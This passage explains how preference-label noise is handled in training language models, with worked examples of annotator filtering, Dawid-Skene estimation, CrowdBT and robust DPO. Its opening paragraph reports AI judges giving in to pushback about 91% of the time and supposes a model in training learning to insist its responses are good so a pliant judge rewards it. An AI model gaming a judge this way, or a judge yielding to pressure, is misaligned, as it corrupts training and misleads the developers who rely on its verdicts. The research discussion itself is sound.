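In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This doesn't necessarily mean the original choices were bad, and developers usually ask a judge for one verdict without arguing. The weakness matters more if a model in training learns to insist in its responses that they are good, because a judge that gives in easily might reward them. Wu's tests didn't cover that case, and several of the models tested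 are now at least a generation old.

A developer that replaces annotators with an AI judge also has to check the judge, usually against human choices. If some of those choices secretly came from an AI, the judge will look better than it is. Suppose a judge matches careful people on 75% of pairs, and annotators copied the same model on 30% of the test comparisons. Its measured agreement will be $0.7 \times 75\% + 0.3 \times 100\%$, or 82.5%. A developer that uses AI for most of its labels therefore still needs a small set of human ones, preferably from people it can watch working or has good reason to trust.

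## Deciding which labels to drop, weight or correct

When annotation ends, a buyer usually knows that some labels are careless, but not exactly which ones. The buyer can drop suspect annotators or comparisons, give reliable annotators more weight, or change the training formula to allow for errors. All three options require a way to recognise errors, and without an answer key, the usual sign of an error is disagreement with other people.

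### Dropping annotators

Survey researchers often remove careless respondents after a survey closes, using signs such as failed attention checks, impossible speed and long runs of one answer. In some of the studies described earlier, this hardly changed the main results. But it can change who is represented, because attention varies with age, gender and education. Under the earlier checking plan, 17% of careful annotators with unusual tastes would fail, compared with 0.5% of other careful annotators. If those with unusual tastes make up 20% of careful annotators, dropping everyone who fails would cut their share to about 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, although the count described earlier suggests that the removal accounts for only 11%.

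Dropping annotators can also waste good labels. If 30 of the 100 annotators in the running example always guess and the rest are careful, dropping the 30 raises the value of the data on close pairs from the equivalent of 9,800 careful labels to 14,000. But if half of the 100 have an effort rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, dropping the lower half reduces the value from 9,800 to $10{,}000 \times 0.9^2$, or 8,100.

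In the coin-flip model, dropping an annotator helps only if their effort rate is below half the other annotators' average. An annotator who pays attention at least half the time is therefore worth keeping. This rule doesn't cover annotators who use a shortcut, since their labels add bias as well as noise.

### Dropping comparisons

A program can look for individual labels that seem wrong instead of judging annotators. Pan and colleagues built a method that drops labels which contradict those of similar examples. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then matches labelled examples with the reward model's predictions, favouring pairs that are close in meaning and whose label and prediction are close. It matches only a set share of the examples, ideally the share whose labels are correct, and ignores the rest in that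 round of training.

The researchers reversed some labels in HelpSteer, which reduced the reward model's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, slightly better than the best competing method's 0.066. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. Judging responses by length is such a pattern, and if most annotators do it, the labels that contradict their neighbours will be the careful ones.

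Cho and colleagues look for fragile preferences instead. Their method, GAPO, slightly shifts the language model's parameters in the direction that most weakens the model's preferences across a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preference weakens most. In a test with 20% of labels reversed at random, 30% of the labels in the most suspect fifth were wrong, compared with 17% in the least suspect fifth.

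That signal is too weak to justify deleting any labels. Dropping the most suspect fifth would lower the flip rate only from 20% to 17.5%, and by the inverse-square rule the smaller dataset would be worth slightly less than the full one. Cho and colleagues use the signal only to adjust weights, and they warn against treating it as a detector of wrong labels.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

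An algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 is a standard way to find reliable annotators without an answer key. It estimates the right answers and each person's accuracy together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 44, Ana and Ben outvote Chloe on 30, Ana and Chloe outvote Ben on 14, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana on 12. A simplified version of the algorithm assumes that each person has a single accuracy rate and that responses A and B are equally likely to be the better one.

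1. The algorithm starts by taking the majority choice as correct. Ana then has an accuracy of 88%, Ben 86% and Chloe 70%.
2. It uses these figures to work out how likely each majority is to be right. When Ben and Chloe outvote Ana, the probability is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.86 \times 0.70}{0.12 \times 0.86 \times 0.70 + 0.88 \times 0.14 \times 0.30} = 0.66$$

3. It recalculates everyone's accuracy using these probabilities. Ana now gets credit for 0.34 of a correct answer on each of the 12 comparisons where the others outvoted her. The new accuracies are 86%, 84% and 63%.
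4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The accuracies settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. At those values, Ana is right 60% of the time when the other two outvote her, so the algorithm uses her label instead of the majority's on those 12 comparisons.

All of this comes from how often each pair of people agree. If their accuracies are $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2q_1-1)(2q_2-1)$$

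Of 100 shared comparisons, Ana agrees with Ben on 74 and with Chloe on 58, while Ben and Chloe agree on 56. If Ben and Chloe had agreed on 60 instead, the estimated accuracies would be 81% for Ana, 89% for Ben and 63% for Chloe, and the majority label would stand. A hundred comparisons are too few to overrule anyone with confidence.

When annotators share a shortcut, the algorithm's accuracy estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose Ben and Chloe always choose the longer response, while Ana judges carefully and agrees with them 60% of the time. The algorithm will estimate their accuracy at 100% and hers at 60%.

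### A test on real disagreement

Most recent methods for noisy preferences have been tested only on artificial errors. One exception is *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which applies the full Dawid-Skene algorithm to two datasets in which several people judged each pair. The full version estimates a table of probabilities for each annotator instead of a single accuracy, so it can detect, for example, that someone overuses the tie button.

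The researchers dropped comparisons whose most likely true answer was a tie and gave the rest more weight when reliable annotators agreed. The weights varied little, from 0.5 for an evenly split vote to 0.88 for a unanimous one. The researchers then trained two language models with three methods, including DPO, and used AI judges to score the models on three measures. Of the 36 scores, 32 improved, 15 of them significantly. With DPO on the MultiPref dataset, for example, one model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

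Most of this gain came from the choice of labels. Without the weights, the win rate was still 45.4%, but without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%, lower than with ordinary DPO. The algorithm classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, so it removed many contested pairs. Removing those pairs may have helped as much as estimating which annotators were reliable.

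Results on the second dataset, HelpSteer2, give some support to this explanation. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues grouped ratings by their position in each pair's list and treated each position as one annotator. Most scores improved even though these "annotators" did not correspond to individual people. In MultiPref, some annotators had low reliability scores because they had labelled very few pairs.

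### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

The Dawid-Skene algorithm treats every comparison as a separate question. In 2013, Chen and colleagues linked comparisons through Bradley-Terry scores in a model called CrowdBT. Annotator $k$ chooses A with probability

$$P_k(\text{choose A}) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + \frac{1-\eta_k}{2}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the coin-flip model with a separate effort rate for each annotator. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives an equivalent formula based on $q$, the probability that an annotator reports the preference that the scores imply, and $\eta = 2q-1$. An annotator with $q$ below one half has a negative η, and the model in effect reverses their labels.

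A program can fit the model by alternately updating the scores and the effort rates. Suppose the current scores put A ahead by 2, and an annotator chooses B. In ordinary training, this label pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.88. In CrowdBT, the gradient is 0.60 if the annotator's effort rate is 0.9, and only 0.12 if it is 0.4.

Scores can become unstable when there are few comparisons. Bugakova and colleagues describe Chen's solution of adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a Bayesian model that also estimates each annotator's quality. Other models give each annotator a steeper or flatter Bradley-Terry curve, much as Liu and colleagues use a flatter curve for low effort. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026)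 describes a version in which annotators with nearly flat curves have little influence.

These models suit a fixed set of items, such as 20 chatbots that each appear in thousands of comparisons. In preference data, most responses appear only once or a few times, so a reward model has to supply the scores. The program can then estimate an annotator's effort from how often they agree with the reward model, even with one label per pair. But if a careful annotator would agree with it only 70% of the time, an effort rate estimated from 200 labels has a margin of error of about ±0.3. If the reward model has learned to favour length, the estimates will also favour annotators who simply choose the longer response.

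### How much overlap reliability estimates need

With one label per comparison, the simplified Dawid-Skene algorithm can't estimate annotators' accuracy, because an annotator with accuracy $q$ chooses A with probability $\tfrac{q}{2}+\tfrac{1-q}{2}$, which is one half for any $q$. Labels from two annotators on the same comparisons reveal only their combined reliability. Estimating each one's accuracy requires a third annotator who shares comparisons with both. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several labels per pair, and many open datasets don't identify annotators.

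A useful estimate of an annotator's effort rate requires many comparisons that other people have also judged. In the running example, suppose someone else also judges each of an annotator's 200 comparisons, careful people split 90 to 10 on them, and everyone has an effort rate of 0.7. The margin of error on one annotator's effort rate is still about ±0.3, and reducing it to ±0.1 takes about 1,700 shared comparisons. Having two people judge each pair also halves the number of different pairs that 20,000 labels can cover. Hiring 20 people to make 1,000 comparisons each, instead of 100 people to make 200 each, would reduce the margin to ±0.13 but represent fewer tastes.

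Precise weights often add little value. If half the annotators have an effort rate of 0.9 and half 0.5, ideal weights raise the value of the labels from 9,800 to 10,600, or 8%. When 30 people always guess, ideal weights raise it by 43%, but a buyer can do equally well by dropping those 30. Gold questions and repeated comparisons are usually a cheaper way to find them, and they don't require different annotators to label the same ordinary pairs.

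### Correcting the loss

A buyer with one label per pair and no identifiers can still correct for an overall flip rate. The best-known method is robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. If $L(\text{chosen, rejected})$ is the usual penalty for a label and ε is the flip rate, the corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{chosen, rejected}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{rejected, chosen})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

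In the first example of training, the penalty was 0.31 for a label that favoured A and 1.31 for one that favoured B. With ε at 15%, the corrected penalties are 0.10 and 1.53. If A is the right label and 15% of labels are flipped, the average penalty is $0.85 \times 0.10 + 0.15 \times 1.53$, or 0.31, the same as with clean data. The correction removes the effect of the flips on average, but it makes each wrong label more influential.

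It assumes that the buyer knows ε, that ε is below one half, and that every comparison has the same chance of a flip. If a share $P$ of labels favours A and the buyer assumes a flip rate of $\hat\epsilon$, the correction trains the model towards

$$\frac{P-\hat\epsilon}{1-2\hat\epsilon}$$

In the coin-flip example, guessing turned a 90% preference into 78%. Assuming the true flip rate of 15% recovers the 90%, and assuming 5% gives 81%. Assuming 25% gives 106%, which is impossible, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it.

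In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put the flip rate inside the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that the recorded label favours A becomes $(1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\epsilon$. This is CrowdBT with the same effort rate, $\eta = 1-2\epsilon$, for every annotator. Xu and colleagues use the same formula but estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison from features such as length.

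The table shows how strongly one label affects the scores, assuming a flip rate of 15%. The gap is the model's current score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.

| Current gap | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flip rate inside the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| −5 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.03 |

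Robust DPO gives every label more weight than standard DPO does, including labels that already match the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues' method gives almost no weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability, which helps if those labels are mistakes.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in people's preferences. Their method, which doesn't assume a flip rate, starts with an estimated probability $q$ that one response is better and trains against the least favourable probability within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of it, where ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ at 0.04, that distance is 0.10 when $q$ is 0.6 and 0.04 when $q$ is 0.95. This discourages confidence on close pairs, but the method needs a good estimate of $q$, which a single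 label can't provide. Kim and colleagues took their labels from a language model.

### Results under random and patterned flips

The results below come from training with different shares of labels reversed. Cho and colleagues ran the first two experiments, Wang and colleagues the third, and Xu and colleagues the fourth. Dr. DPO, another robust method, gives less influence to labels that are hard for the model to fit.

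| Experiment and measure | Method | 0% reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, accuracy | DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| | Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| | GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| Flips that favour shorter responses, accuracy | DPO | 63.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| | Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| | GAPO | 66.8% | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| Random flips, win rate | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
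| | Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| | Flip rate inside the formula | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Flips that depend on content, accuracy | DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| | Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| | Separate flip rate for each comparison | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Robust losses helped when labels were flipped at random, but were much less dependable when the flips followed a pattern. Dr. DPO fell below chance when Cho and colleagues reversed 40% of labels to favour shorter responses. The model probably learned this pattern and fit the honest labels that contradicted it poorly, which would have led Dr. DPO to give those labels less weight. Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of labels in a pattern that depended on content.

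Some of the gains may have little to do with correcting flipped labels. On a second dataset of summaries, Wang and colleagues found that robust DPO beat ordinary DPO by 86% to 72% before they had reversed any labels. IPO, which was not designed for flipped labels, scored 87%. Robust DPO may have helped by handling errors already in the original labels, but restraining overfitting could produce the same gain. For separate reward models, the robust correction barely changed the average win rate with one base model, from 75.5% to 75.7%, while Wang and colleagues' version raised it to 79.4%.

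The design of the test partly explains why the last row of the table looks almost too good. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse using a formula based on features such as length, then corrected them with a formula of the same type that used only length. Their features also don't show which response is longer, so the method can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that they are wrong only when the shorter response is better, which is the error annotators make when they use length as a shortcut.

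None of these experiments used errors from annotators known to be careless. The 0% columns for Anthropic's data include whatever mistakes its crowdworkers made, but nobody knows which labels are wrong. Before relying on a robust loss, a buyer could train with and without it on their own data and compare the results on a small set of carefully collected labels.

### When disagreement is a preference

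All these methods can treat a minority's honest preference as an error, which is the main objection to them. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers, a few consistently prefer short ones, and the two groups therefore disagree on 30% of clear-cut pairs. A careful annotator in the minority matches the majority on the other 70%. CrowdBT gives that annotator an effort rate of 0.4, the same as someone who guesses on 60% of comparisons. If the groups disagreed on more than half the pairs, CrowdBT would reverse the minority's labels.

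Correcting the loss can have the same effect without identifying any annotators. Wang and colleagues assume that each pair has one right answer and advise setting the assumed flip rate high enough to cover any likely noise. If careful annotators disagree 60 to 40 and the assumed flip rate is 40%, the correction trains the model towards giving the majority's choice a probability of 100%.

Researchers in pluralistic alignment want models to reflect people's differing values, and they see disagreement as information worth keeping. They have proposed reward models tailored to individuals, and others that predict a range of opinions instead of one score. A simpler step is to train on every vote. The reward model then learns a 60% preference from a three-to-two split, whereas a majority label would make that split identical to five to none. Huang and colleagues also object to losing this information,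 and describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. But their method still drops the pairs it classes as ties.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some disagreement doesn't reflect preferences. If an annotator has no opinion about a greeting, preserving their rating in a reward model has no value. They recommend dropping these non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning questions that lead people to make up preferences on the spot, and fixing faulty instructions. They would keep disagreement for pluralistic methods only when it reflects real preferences. They also doubt that a more elaborate noise model could replace these distinctions, because a low reliability score doesn't show whether an answer contains no information or depends on the question's wording.

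Both sides have a point, and a buyer doesn't have to pick one for a whole dataset. Buyers can often distinguish unusual taste from inattention by repeating comparisons. In the example above, the careful minority annotator and the person who guesses on 60% of comparisons both match the majority 70% of the time. But if careful people repeat 95% of their choices, the minority annotator will almost always pass the earlier check of 20 repeats, while the guesser will pass only about 18% of the time. It is therefore safer to weight annotators by how often they agree with themselves than by how often they agree with others.

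Annotators who always take the same shortcut or misread "helpful" in the same way can still have high self-agreement. To detect misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or using differential item functioning, a statistical test of whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike respond differently to a particular question. Annotators whose preferences depend on a prompt's wording can also give the same answer when the exact prompt is repeated, so some repeats should use a reworded prompt.

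The opposite mistake is to discard a preference that is real but weak. Someone who would choose A on 75% of occasions gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. So does someone with firm views whose attention lapses at random, with an effort rate of 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference can be worth training on. The clear-cut repeats in the earlier checking plan help to distinguish weak preferences from lapses in attention. The buyer has to plan these repeats before annotation starts, because the widely used preference datasets rarely contain the same response rated twice by the same person.
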